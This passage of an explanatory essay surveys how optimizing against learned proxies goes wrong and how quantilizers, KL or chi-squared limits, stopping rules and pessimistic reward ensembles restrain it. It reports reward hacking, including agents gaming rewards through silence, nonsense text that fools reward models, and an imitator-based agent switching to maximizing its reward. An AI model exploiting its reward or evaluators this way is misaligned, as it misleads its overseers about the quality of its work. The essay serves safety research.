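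They also searched for images that activate a unit inside AlexNet that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector. The search found human and dog faces, but also the windows of a house. Images of houses are realistic, so a prior that favours realism does not help exclude this kind of error.

### Guiding a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until an image remains. Its estimate of the noise provides the gradient of log p, much as R does above. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, added a classifier's gradient at each step, a method known as *classifier guidance*. The result is approximately a random draw from a distribution proportional to

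$$p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^w$$

The logarithm of this is log p(x) + w log p(y|x), so the score is now the logarithm of the classifier's probability. The table shows their results for a diffusion model that also took the class as an input.

| Weight w | Inception score | FID | Generated images that resemble real ones | Real variety covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 101 | 10.9 | 69% | 63% |
| 1 | 187 | 4.6 | 82% | 52% |
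| 10 | 284 | 9.1 | 88% | 32% |

The Inception score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. FID compares the images' statistics with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better. As the weight grows, the Inception score keeps rising while FID improves and then worsens, which resembles overoptimization in language models. But the images don't turn into noise. By these measures, individual images keep getting more realistic, and they mainly lose variety.

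Part of the reason may be that the logarithm of a probability can't exceed zero. Suppose a classifier gives the starfish photograph a 90% probability and the coloured noise 99.99%. The logarithms differ by only 0.105, so the noise would need a weight of about 9,500 to beat the photograph, compared with 29 under the scores in the first table. Reward models for language usually have no such upper limit.

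The weight w can also be too low. Dhariwal and Nichol tested a diffusion model that didn't take the class as an input. At w = 1, the classifier assigned the right class a probability of about 50%, but the images didn't look like that class. At w = 10, they matched the class much better.

Classifier guidance steers a diffusion model along the gradient of an extra classifier trained on noisy images. Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that this resembles an adversarial attack on the classifier. The Inception score and FID also rely on classifiers, so guidance might improve these scores partly by fooling the classifiers used to compute them.

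They therefore trained one diffusion model to work both with and without a class label, by removing the label at random during training. If ε(x, c) is its noise estimate for image x with label c, and ε(x) is its estimate without a label, *classifier-free guidance* uses

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x,c) - w\,\epsilon(x)$$

This exaggerates whatever difference the label makes. If the estimates for one pixel are 0.5 with the label and 0.3 without it, a weight of 3 gives 1.1, which is more than either. Ho and Salimans obtained a similar trade-off between quality and variety without using any classifier's gradient, so the earlier improvement probably wasn't just an effect of fooling classifiers. Even without a classifier, though, a large weight still reduces variety.

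According to *Generative Models* (2026), classifier-free guidance gives much better images in practice than classifier guidance because a classifier can ignore most of an image and still predict its label, while a model of p(x|c) has to account for the whole image. The same reasoning may apply to value models, since a network trained only to compare plans can ignore any feature that rarely affects the comparison.

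Another remedy is to keep the classifier but make it harder to fool. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used an adversarially trained classifier for guidance, and human raters clearly preferred the resulting images to those from ordinary classifier guidance.

### Protein designs in the laboratory

Protein design allows a stricter test because a laboratory can measure whether a design works. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. AlphaFold2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence and gives a confidence score for its prediction.

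Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used this confidence as a proxy score. They started from random sequences and searched for ones that AlphaFold2 confidently predicted would fold and join into symmetric groups. They then tried to produce 150 high-scoring designs in bacteria. Almost none dissolved in useful amounts, though working proteins of this kind should. They suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, which they compared to the unrealistic images that fool classifiers.

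They then kept the predicted shapes but discarded the sequences. ProteinMPNN, a network trained on the structures of known proteins, generated 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape. It acts as a generative prior over sequences for a given shape. The researchers used AlphaFold2 again to choose which new designs to test.

| | Optimized against AlphaFold2 | Rewritten by ProteinMPNN |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
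| Produced in soluble form at high levels | Virtually none | 71 |
| Median soluble yield per litre of culture | 9 mg | 247 mg |

Of the 96 rewritten designs, 50 had about the expected size, and a more precise test confirmed the right number of joined chains in at least 21. Seven crystal structures closely matched the predicted shapes. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes the same experiment but counts 73 soluble designs instead of 71.

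The contrast is large, but more than the prior changed. The original search ran AlphaFold2 hundreds of times per design, while the later selection was among only a few dozen sequences, so weaker optimization may explain part of the improvement. The 96 designs also came from a subset of the shapes and had to pass a stricter filter.

ProteinMPNN also improved designs that had never been optimized against a neural network. In another test, Dauparas and colleagues compared it with Rosetta, a program that looks for the sequence with the lowest calculated energy. 40% of Rosetta's sequences were soluble and none formed the right group of chains, while 88% of ProteinMPNN's were soluble and 27.7% formed the right group. ProteinMPNN may therefore produce better sequences in general, regardless of what was wrong with the originals.

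A check with a second structure predictor, an updated version of RoseTTAFold, strengthens the case that the original sequences were adversarial. It didn't confidently predict the intended shapes for most of them, but it did for almost all of the rewritten ones. The original sequences had apparently exploited errors specific to AlphaFold2.

Rewriting the sequence can't help if the search has exploited an error about the shape. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* describes designs for one family of repetitive shapes that failed in the laboratory despite high AlphaFold2 confidence, possibly because the shapes themselves weren't physically achievable. The search had found these designs unusually fast, sometimes within five rounds, which at first looked promising. Even when rewriting the sequence helps, the result can be modest. In *Replicating PET Hydrolytic Activity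 by Positioning Active Sites*, ProteinMPNN raised the yield of one designed enzyme, but only to about 2.5 mg per litre.

### The argument from faces

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) suggests that AI systems might learn human values as well as generative models learn what realistic faces look like. Grace is responding to Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, and argues that faces are fragile in the same sense, because leaving out the nose ruins a face just as leaving out boredom might ruin human values. Yet face generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns from a lot of data tends to make smaller mistakes.

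Grace also argues that more data should shrink these mistakes further, and that people's values differ from one another too. She asks what value system could be close enough to human values to emerge from training and still be disastrous. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended values during training, since its real values could be almost anything.

One reply is that a face generator draws a typical face, whereas a search for the best plan resembles a search for the image with the highest face score. The experiments on classifiers show that such an image may not look like a face at all.

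The most probable option can be unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a hundred tosses usually give about 60 heads, but the single most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, which practically never occurs. A model can therefore be excellent for drawing samples and still give strange results when a program searches for the output to which the model assigns the highest probability.

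One reply is that developers don't have to use a model this way. People get good images from image generators by sampling, and an AI system might produce good plans by sampling too. Suppose a model has learned to write plans that reviewers rate as excellent, and reviewers were wrong about 1% of the plans they rated excellent. A random plan from the model would then be bad about 1% of the time. But a search for the plan with the highest predicted rating could pick a bad one every time, if the plans that misled reviewers also scored highest.

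I find the rejoinder convincing for tasks that people already do well, because the data contain plenty of good plans to imitate. A 1% failure rate could still be too high if a single bad plan can do irreparable harm. Sampling is also less useful when the task requires results better than almost anything in the data. A fairly weak search can find a good enough plan if one sample in 1,000 qualifies, but if only one in a trillion does, the system needs a much stronger search, and errors in the scores matter far more.

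Another objection is that human judgements are less reliable training data for plans than for faces. People are excellent judges of whether a picture shows a face, so a model that matches their judgement has learned the right thing. They are much worse at judging what a complicated plan would do, so a model could learn perfectly which plans people approve of and still recommend plans that only look good. This suggests an answer to Grace's question. The surgery model is nearly right about ordinary plans and has no obvious missing part, but it treats a shorter waiting list as fewer sick people.

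A face generator also shows only that a network can represent what faces are like. An AI system could represent human values just as accurately without using them to choose its actions.

### Where the restraint fails

A generative prior is also a learned model, so a search can exploit its errors as well as the value model's. In the starfish example, if the prior mistakenly gave the coloured noise a log p of −20 instead of −1,000, the noise would win once the weight reached about 0.6, instead of 31. Restricting the search to a generator's outputs has a similar weakness, because unusual codes can produce unusual images.

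Realistic options can also be harmful, because the prior measures how typical a plan is rather than its quality. The paperwork plan in the surgery example resembles an ordinary administrative rule, so a generative model of hospital policies might assign it a higher probability than a good but unfamiliar reform.

For the same reason, a prior can exclude valuable new ideas. It penalizes a brilliant plan and a disastrous one equally if they are equally improbable, so only the value model can distinguish between them. If the value model overrates the disastrous plan, giving it enough weight to admit the brilliant plan will admit the disastrous one too.

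The protein experiments suggest a partial solution. ProteinMPNN restricted the sequences but not the shapes, and many of the shapes were unlike any known protein. Developers could similarly apply a prior to the parts of a plan where familiar methods work well and leave the rest unrestricted. But Wicky and colleagues could test their unusual designs safely in a laboratory, which is often impossible for a plan that affects the world.

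The restraint also weakens if developers retrain the generative model to produce higher-scoring outputs. The retrained model assigns those outputs a higher probability, even if they are unrealistic, so it can no longer serve as an independent check unless developers compare it with a saved copy of the original.

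## Limiting how far behaviour may move from a baseline

Developers can also keep a saved copy of the original system as a baseline and limit how far optimization moves behaviour away from it. Suppose the baseline almost never does anything disastrous. If optimization can't make any action much more likely than it was under the baseline, disasters stay rare, even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous or where the value model is wrong.

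### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the simplest limit of this kind, the *quantilizer*, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. A quantilizer ranks the baseline's options by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best. In the surgery example, the baseline might be the plans that hospital staff would write, weighted by how likely the staff are to write each one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick a random plan from the highest-scoring 1%.

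Let Q(a) be the baseline's probability of option a, and P(a) the quantilizer's. Discarding everything below the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining option by 1/q, so P(a) is never more than Q(a)/q. If C(a) is the harm an option does, and is never negative, then

$$E_P[C]=\sum_a P(a)\,C(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a)=\frac{E_Q[C]}{q}$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. If staff would write a disastrous plan one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one at most one time in 10,000. The probability is that high only if every disastrous plan scores in the top 1%. A program that took the best of a billion such plans would have about 1,000 disasters among its options, and it would pick one whenever the value model overrated it enough to rank it first.

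Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it makes no option more than n times as likely as it was under the baseline. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 samples averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages 2.67. Both multiply the risk by at most 100. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, quantilizing is the optimal strategy under a limit of this kind.

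A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building such agents, objected that the guarantee disappears if the value model can overrate an option by an unlimited amount. The guarantee actually holds as long as the baseline's average harm is finite, but developers may be unable to estimate that average. If one plan in a million does a million units of harm, it adds one unit to the average, but a test of 10,000 plans has only a 1% chance of including it.

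### Limits based on divergence

Other limits allow a few options to become much more likely, as long as the distribution as a whole stays close to the baseline. Let X be the value model's error, with mean μ and standard deviation σ under the baseline. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the squared change in relative probability:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}-1\right)^2$$

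The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much the average error can grow:

$$E_P[X]-\mu=\sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}-1\right)\big(X(x)-\mu\big)\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

KL divergence gives a different bound. For any positive number t,

$$E_P[X]-\mu\;\le\;\frac{D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log E_Q\big[e^{t(X-\mu)}\big]}{t}$$

If the error's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. The value of t that makes the right side smallest then gives

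$$E_P[X]-\mu\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The chi-squared bound allows the average error to grow by up to 9.9σ, and the KL bound by up to 3.0σ. If the error is normally distributed and the search selects only for error, the average grows by 2.7σ, which is close to the KL bound.

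Neither bound assumes that error is independent of true value. If the proxy score rises by more than the error could, the rest of the increase must come from true value.

Some measures of distance give no such protection. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a limit on the total probability that optimization may move. If the limit is 1%, an agent gets the highest score by moving the whole 1% to its top-scoring action, even if the baseline would never take that action. A finite limit on KL divergence rules out any action that has zero probability under the baseline.

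### When a KL limit fails

The KL bound gives no protection against heavy-tailed error, because the average of exp(tX) is then infinite for every positive t. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then reaches any average proxy score one likes while staying as close to the baseline in KL divergence as one likes. To construct it, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score. If F(t) is the baseline's own chance of exceeding t, the KL divergence is at most about

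$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{F(t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. In this example, F(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10.

| Threshold t | Outputs above it | Gain in average score | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 14.9 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
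| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The last policy behaves like the baseline, except that about one in 100,000 of its outputs has an enormous score. Its average true value hardly changes if true value has light tails. KL divergence takes only the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, weighted by how often the policy produces that output. Chi-squared divergence squares the increase, so a limit on it would exclude all three policies.

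The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training with a KL penalty will usually find them. They think score and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might also raise true value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. Once a policy has a rare exploit, it may raise its score more by making the exploit more extreme than by writing better answers. A cap on the score would prevent this, but caps can do harm where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to stop a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

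Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random texts with each of two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and used the larger model to score 16,000 replies from a chatbot. The scores for the replies were approximately normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random text. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random text had heavy tails.

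Since random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched directly for high-scoring text. The best text they found scored only 1.9 points above the chatbot's average, and the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the baseline and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. Ordinary selection among replies raises it far more at the same distance.

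The search covered very little of the more than 10^2000 possible texts. Zhang and colleagues later found optimized nonsense that scored about 26 points above GPT-5's answers under a different reward model. But if a baseline were as unlikely to write that nonsense, producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.26 points and use 13 nats of KL divergence. An exploit is dangerous under a KL limit only if its score is very high relative to how unlikely the baseline is to write it, so a fluent exploit that the baseline already writes sometimes is a greater worry than gibberish.

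### Staying close in situations as well as actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used chi-squared divergence to train agents on flawed rewards. They assume that proxy score and true value have a positive correlation r under the baseline. Let ΔU and ΔV be the gains in proxy score and true value, each measured in standard deviations under the baseline. Then

$$\Delta V\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta U-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

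Suppose a quantilizer makes a single choice, proxy scores are normally distributed and r = 0.9. With q = 0.1, the formula guarantees a rise in true value of at least 0.5 standard deviations. With q = 0.01, it only guarantees that true value falls by no more than 1.9. If r were 0.99, even q = 0.01 would guarantee a gain of at least 1.3. Developers can measure everything on the formula's right-hand side except r, which they would have to estimate from true scores for a sample of baseline behaviour.

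An agent that acts over many steps can choose nearly the same actions as the baseline and still end up in very different situations. One of Laidlaw's simulated agents gives insulin to diabetes patients, and its flawed reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. By giving slightly less than the baseline each time, it gradually moves patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit how far the agent's *occupancy measure*, which is how often it is in each situation and takes each action there, may move from the baseline's. Nobody can calculate this divergence directly for a large task, so they train a second network to tell the agent's situations from the baseline's and use its output to estimate the divergence.

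The table gives the median true reward in five tasks. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Baseline | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
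| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a limit, every agent did worse than its baseline. Limiting occupancy recovered most of the possible improvement for traffic and glucose, but little of it for pandemic policy, where the flawed reward left out the political downsides of decisions. For the chatbot, which makes only one choice per prompt, limiting actions is equivalent to limiting occupancy, and the difference between the two results was small compared with the variation between runs.

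These figures somewhat overstate how well every kind of limit works, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the strength that gave the best true reward. A developer who can't measure true reward can't choose the strength this way. However, limits on occupancy also worked across a wider range of strengths than limits on actions.

### When to stop

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on true value as ending training early. A developer could therefore stop training early instead of using a penalty, given some way to tell when to stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues use geometry to derive a stopping rule.

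Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure. The possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. Let θ be the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward.

At first, training moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90°, this also raises true value. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only slide along it. The new direction still raises the proxy score, but it may be more than 90° from the true reward's direction, in which case true value falls. Each further face bends the path again, so the proxy score rises less and less with each unit of distance.

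That slowdown tells developers when to stop. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the proxy score rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. The true reward could be up to θ further away, so true value might be falling once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as

$$\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$$

For example, if θ is at most 30°, developers should stop when the proxy score's gain per unit of distance is less than half its maximum.

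Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated tasks. True value rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops optimization as soon as true value might be falling, when usually it would have kept rising. The guarantee also depends on θ, so if developers think the proxy is closer to the true reward than it is, the rule may let them continue for too long.

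### Choosing the baseline

All these methods need a safe baseline. Nobody can write down the full range of sensible human plans with their probabilities, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers training a generative model on human actions and prompting it to write as a good person with a given task. The model might instead imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good. Prompting for an unusually capable person makes the plans more useful but their mistakes more dangerous. If a quantilizer chooses from the rarest plans, the selected text might imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a human expert.

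Cohen and colleagues found a more basic problem. An agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a careful engineer would never disable an alarm, but an imitator trained on limited data gives this a probability of 1 in 22,000. An agent that always disables the alarm is only 10 nats from the imitator, yet infinitely far from the engineer. Training makes the imitator give reasonable probability to whatever the engineer does, but doesn't ensure that it rules out everything the engineer would never do.

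They prove that more data may barely help, even with an ideal imitator. This imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those that short programs can describe. Any hypothesis that fits the data has a rival that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts that people will maximize the agent's reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the rival's program is Δ bits longer, the rival keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first hypothesis. An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to maximizing its reward while adding only roughly Δ bits of KL divergence, or 0.69Δ nats.

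The divergence required depends on how simply a program can describe the reward and a suitable event. Simple events that have never happened become scarcer as the data grow, but extremely slowly, so the allowed divergence has to stay small even with huge amounts of data.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this in a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and another model scored how positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum score. The baseline was Mixtral, a model trained to predict text, which also wrote the student's replies. With a limit of 20 nats on divergence from the baseline over the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself assigned a higher probability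 to more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time.

Real teachers surely respond this way in fewer than 1 conversation in 22,000, so the agent had probably moved more than 10 nats from real human behaviour. GPT-3.5 chose the unoptimized teacher over the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons, and over the 10-nat agent in 85%. Silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the divergence per word was lower. But silence is harmless, and the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would find a simple plan that maximizes its reward in the real world.

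The proposed remedy is an imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give disabling the alarm probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. If the set includes the true hypothesis, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the real person, so a KL limit based on the imitator is at least as strict as one based on the person. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the leftover probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model.

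### Choosing how hard to optimize

Under Goldilocks' Law, some limited amount of optimization beats the baseline, but developers still have to find that amount. Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, argues that they should set it according to how reliable they know the value model to be. This is a form of *soft optimization*, which means deliberately stopping short of the highest score.

Let k be the average amount by which the value model overrates the baseline's options, and let A(q) be the average score of the top fraction q of those options. By the quantilizer bound, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least A(q) − k/q. Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k = 0.05.

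| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible overrating | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

The best guarantee comes from a q of about 0.1. If developers improved the value model until k was 0.001, the best q would be about 0.003, so a more reliable model allows stronger optimization. *When to use quantilization* points out that quantilizing is worthwhile only if fairly common actions are much better than average. Otherwise, imitating the baseline (q = 1) gives a better guarantee. Full optimization, where q approaches 0, almost never gives the best guarantee.

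Gillen would estimate the value model's reliability on examples that developers kept out of its training. He has in mind agents for limited tasks, such as running an experiment or solving a mathematical problem. Such an agent wouldn't need a complete account of human values, because it would avoid outcomes very unlike its examples. He also thinks that learning to recognise when a value model is unreliable is easier than learning human values. A rule as simple as "be less certain the further a case is from the training data" might be enough.

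The method relies on an average error, which can miss rare, enormous errors and doesn't cover unfamiliar situations. Gillen acknowledges the second weakness, and acknowledges that strong optimization would be safe only with a very accurate value model.

### Many small steps

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. If an agent takes ten steps and quantilizes each one with q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the baseline.

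Suppose ten changes to a hospital's rules are each harmless alone but together remove most patients from the waiting list. If staff would make each change one time in ten, independently, they would make all ten once in ten billion times. But if each change scores in the top 10% at its step, the agent makes all ten every time, even though no single step looks unusual.

The risk grows much less if each step's harm doesn't depend on the other steps, because each step's expected harm, and therefore the total, is then at most ten times the baseline's. The larger factor applies when harm comes from a combination of steps, as it would in most long-term plans.

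Quantilizing the whole ten-step plan at once with q = 0.1 would restore the factor of ten. But the agent would pick from the best tenth of complete plans, which is much weaker optimization than picking from the best tenth at every step. It would also have to commit to a plan, or at least to a set of responses, before seeing how the first steps turned out.

### Whether a restrained agent would be useful enough

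Quantilizing works well when useful actions are much more common under the baseline than disastrous ones. If one plan in 1,000 is good enough and one in a billion is disastrous, q = 0.001 keeps the risk to no more than one in a million. Like sampling from a generative model, it helps little with tasks where good plans are extremely rare, because q would have to be so small that the bound would be too loose to be useful.

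Even moderate restraint can take a lot of computing power. The obvious way to quantilize with q = 1/1,000 is to draw about 1,000 plans for each decision, which gives only 10 bits of optimization. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that developers would get more capability by using the same computing power for a larger model. One reader replied that developers could train a model on the selected outputs instead of repeating the selection for every decision. But if they repeat this training, keeping the top tenth of outputs each time, the possible risk grows tenfold with each round, as it does with repeated decisions.

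The same reader thought the essay made the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that fully maximize a score and needn't be safer than the generative models they use as baselines. That is a fair defence, but companies would still face commercial pressure to loosen the limit. A company that does so may get better results for a long time before anything goes wrong, and Gillen expects developers to be tempted to bypass limits that make their agents less capable.

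An agent that only needs a good enough result could still reasonably build an unrestrained maximizer to produce it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would rarely do this if handing decisions to a maximizer is highly unusual under its baseline. This is less reassuring if the baseline imitates programmers, who routinely write programs that maximize scores. If they would start a powerful, unrestrained agent once in 1,000 attempts at a task, the baseline is already unsafe, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could start one up to one time in ten without exceeding its bound.

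## Scoring uncertain options pessimistically

A limit on distance from a baseline penalizes every unusual option, even when there is good evidence about its value. Developers can instead leave the search free and change the score. The agent then ranks options by a deliberately low estimate of their value, and the estimate is lowest where the evidence is poor. The usual formula is

$$L(x)=\mu(x)-\kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

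where μ(x) is the ordinary estimate, σ(x) measures its uncertainty, and κ sets the degree of pessimism. *UNIQ* (2026), a paper on learning from fixed datasets, uses a score of this form.

One way to get both numbers is to train several value models that differ only in their random starting points and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Suppose the health authority has five such models, and κ = 1.

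| Plan | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike patients off for late paperwork | 99, 95, 40, 98, 58 | 78 | 24.4 | 53.6 | 4 |
| Let patients use any hospital in the region | 95, 60, 90, 85, 55 | 77 | 16.3 | 60.7 | 88 |
| Hire two surgeons | 70, 68, 71, 72, 69 | 70 | 1.4 | 68.6 | 71 |

A search for the highest mean picks the paperwork plan. A search for the highest lower estimate hires surgeons.

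If L(x) never exceeds the true value V(x), this rule comes with a guarantee. Let x̂ be the option with the highest lower estimate and x* the best option. Then

$$V(\hat x)\;\ge\;L(\hat x)\;\ge\;L(x^*)\;=\;V(x^*)-\big[V(x^*)-L(x^*)\big]$$

The loss is therefore at most the amount by which L underrates the best option, and uncertainty about terrible options does not raise that limit. The condition fails in the table, because the paperwork plan's lower estimate of 53.6 is far above 4. That estimate is still low enough that the plan is not chosen.

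### Several reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested this on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large gold model in place of human judges. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons and combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The lowest score protects against an overrated reply as long as at least one of the five models doesn't overrate it. In half of the experiment, they deliberately mislabeled 25% of the comparisons, because human judges often disagree on about that share.

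With best-of-n, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, even at 12,500 samples per prompt, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

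With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy maximized their mean score, but only about 20% when the score included the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean apparently exploited errors that only some of the models made.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied errors that all the models in an ensemble make. They trained five language models from scratch, turned each into five reward models, and compared ensembles whose members shared their initial training with ensembles whose members did not. When a single reward model picked the best of n summaries of a Reddit post, a larger reward model scored that summary higher than the baseline's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% when the pick came from an ensemble that shared its initial training, and to 90% when it came from one that didn't.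 Pessimism added little, since averaging the members' scores usually did about as well as any other way of combining them.

Reinforcement learning against these ensembles still produced strange outputs. In the training data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists, but after optimization about 50% of the assistant's replies were. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became short and left out numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy. All the members of each ensemble rewarded these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data.

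Taking the lowest score also requires the reward models to share a common zero. A reward model trained on comparisons can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. If one model's constant is very low, that model will always give the lowest score, and the ensemble gives no more protection than a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained their models to keep the scores for each pair of replies centred near zero.

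Researchers have since extended the idea to DPO, where the policy serves as its own reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies and uses a worst case over the rewards they imply.

### Training a model to underrate unfamiliar designs

A single value model can also learn to be pessimistic. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, wanted to find better designs for things like proteins and robot bodies using only records of past experiments. They trained a network f to minimize

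$$\tfrac12\,E_{D}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(E_{\mu}[f(x)]-E_{D}[f(x)]\Big)$$

The first term fits f to the measured results y in the dataset D. The second term uses a search that starts from designs in the dataset and follows the gradient of f uphill for 50 steps. Training then lowers f on the designs this search reaches, whose distribution is μ, and raises it on the recorded ones. This resembles adversarial training, but it doesn't require correct scores for the new designs, because the method treats high scores on them as suspect.

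If the network could set the score of every design independently, the minimum would be at

$$f(x)=y(x)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{D(x)}-1\right)$$

A design ten times as common among the search's results as in the dataset would lose 9α points. Real networks can't adjust each design's score separately, so the reduction also affects similar designs.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α and some assumptions about smoothness, the predicted scores of the designs this search reaches are on average no higher than their true scores. Individual designs can still have inflated scores. The result covers only the region that training explored, so they also limit the final search to 50 steps.

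They tested the method on seven tasks. The table gives average normalized performance and the result for one task, designing DNA that binds to a particular protein. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Average over seven tasks | DNA task |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 0.750 | 0.977 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 0.829 | 0.984 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 0.852 | 0.986 |
| Conservative model | 0.985 | 0.945 |

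The conservative model was the only method that beat the best recorded design on every task. On the DNA task it did slightly worse than an ordinary model, though the difference was within the variation between runs. These figures are for the best of the 128 designs each method proposed, so they don't show how bad the others were.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

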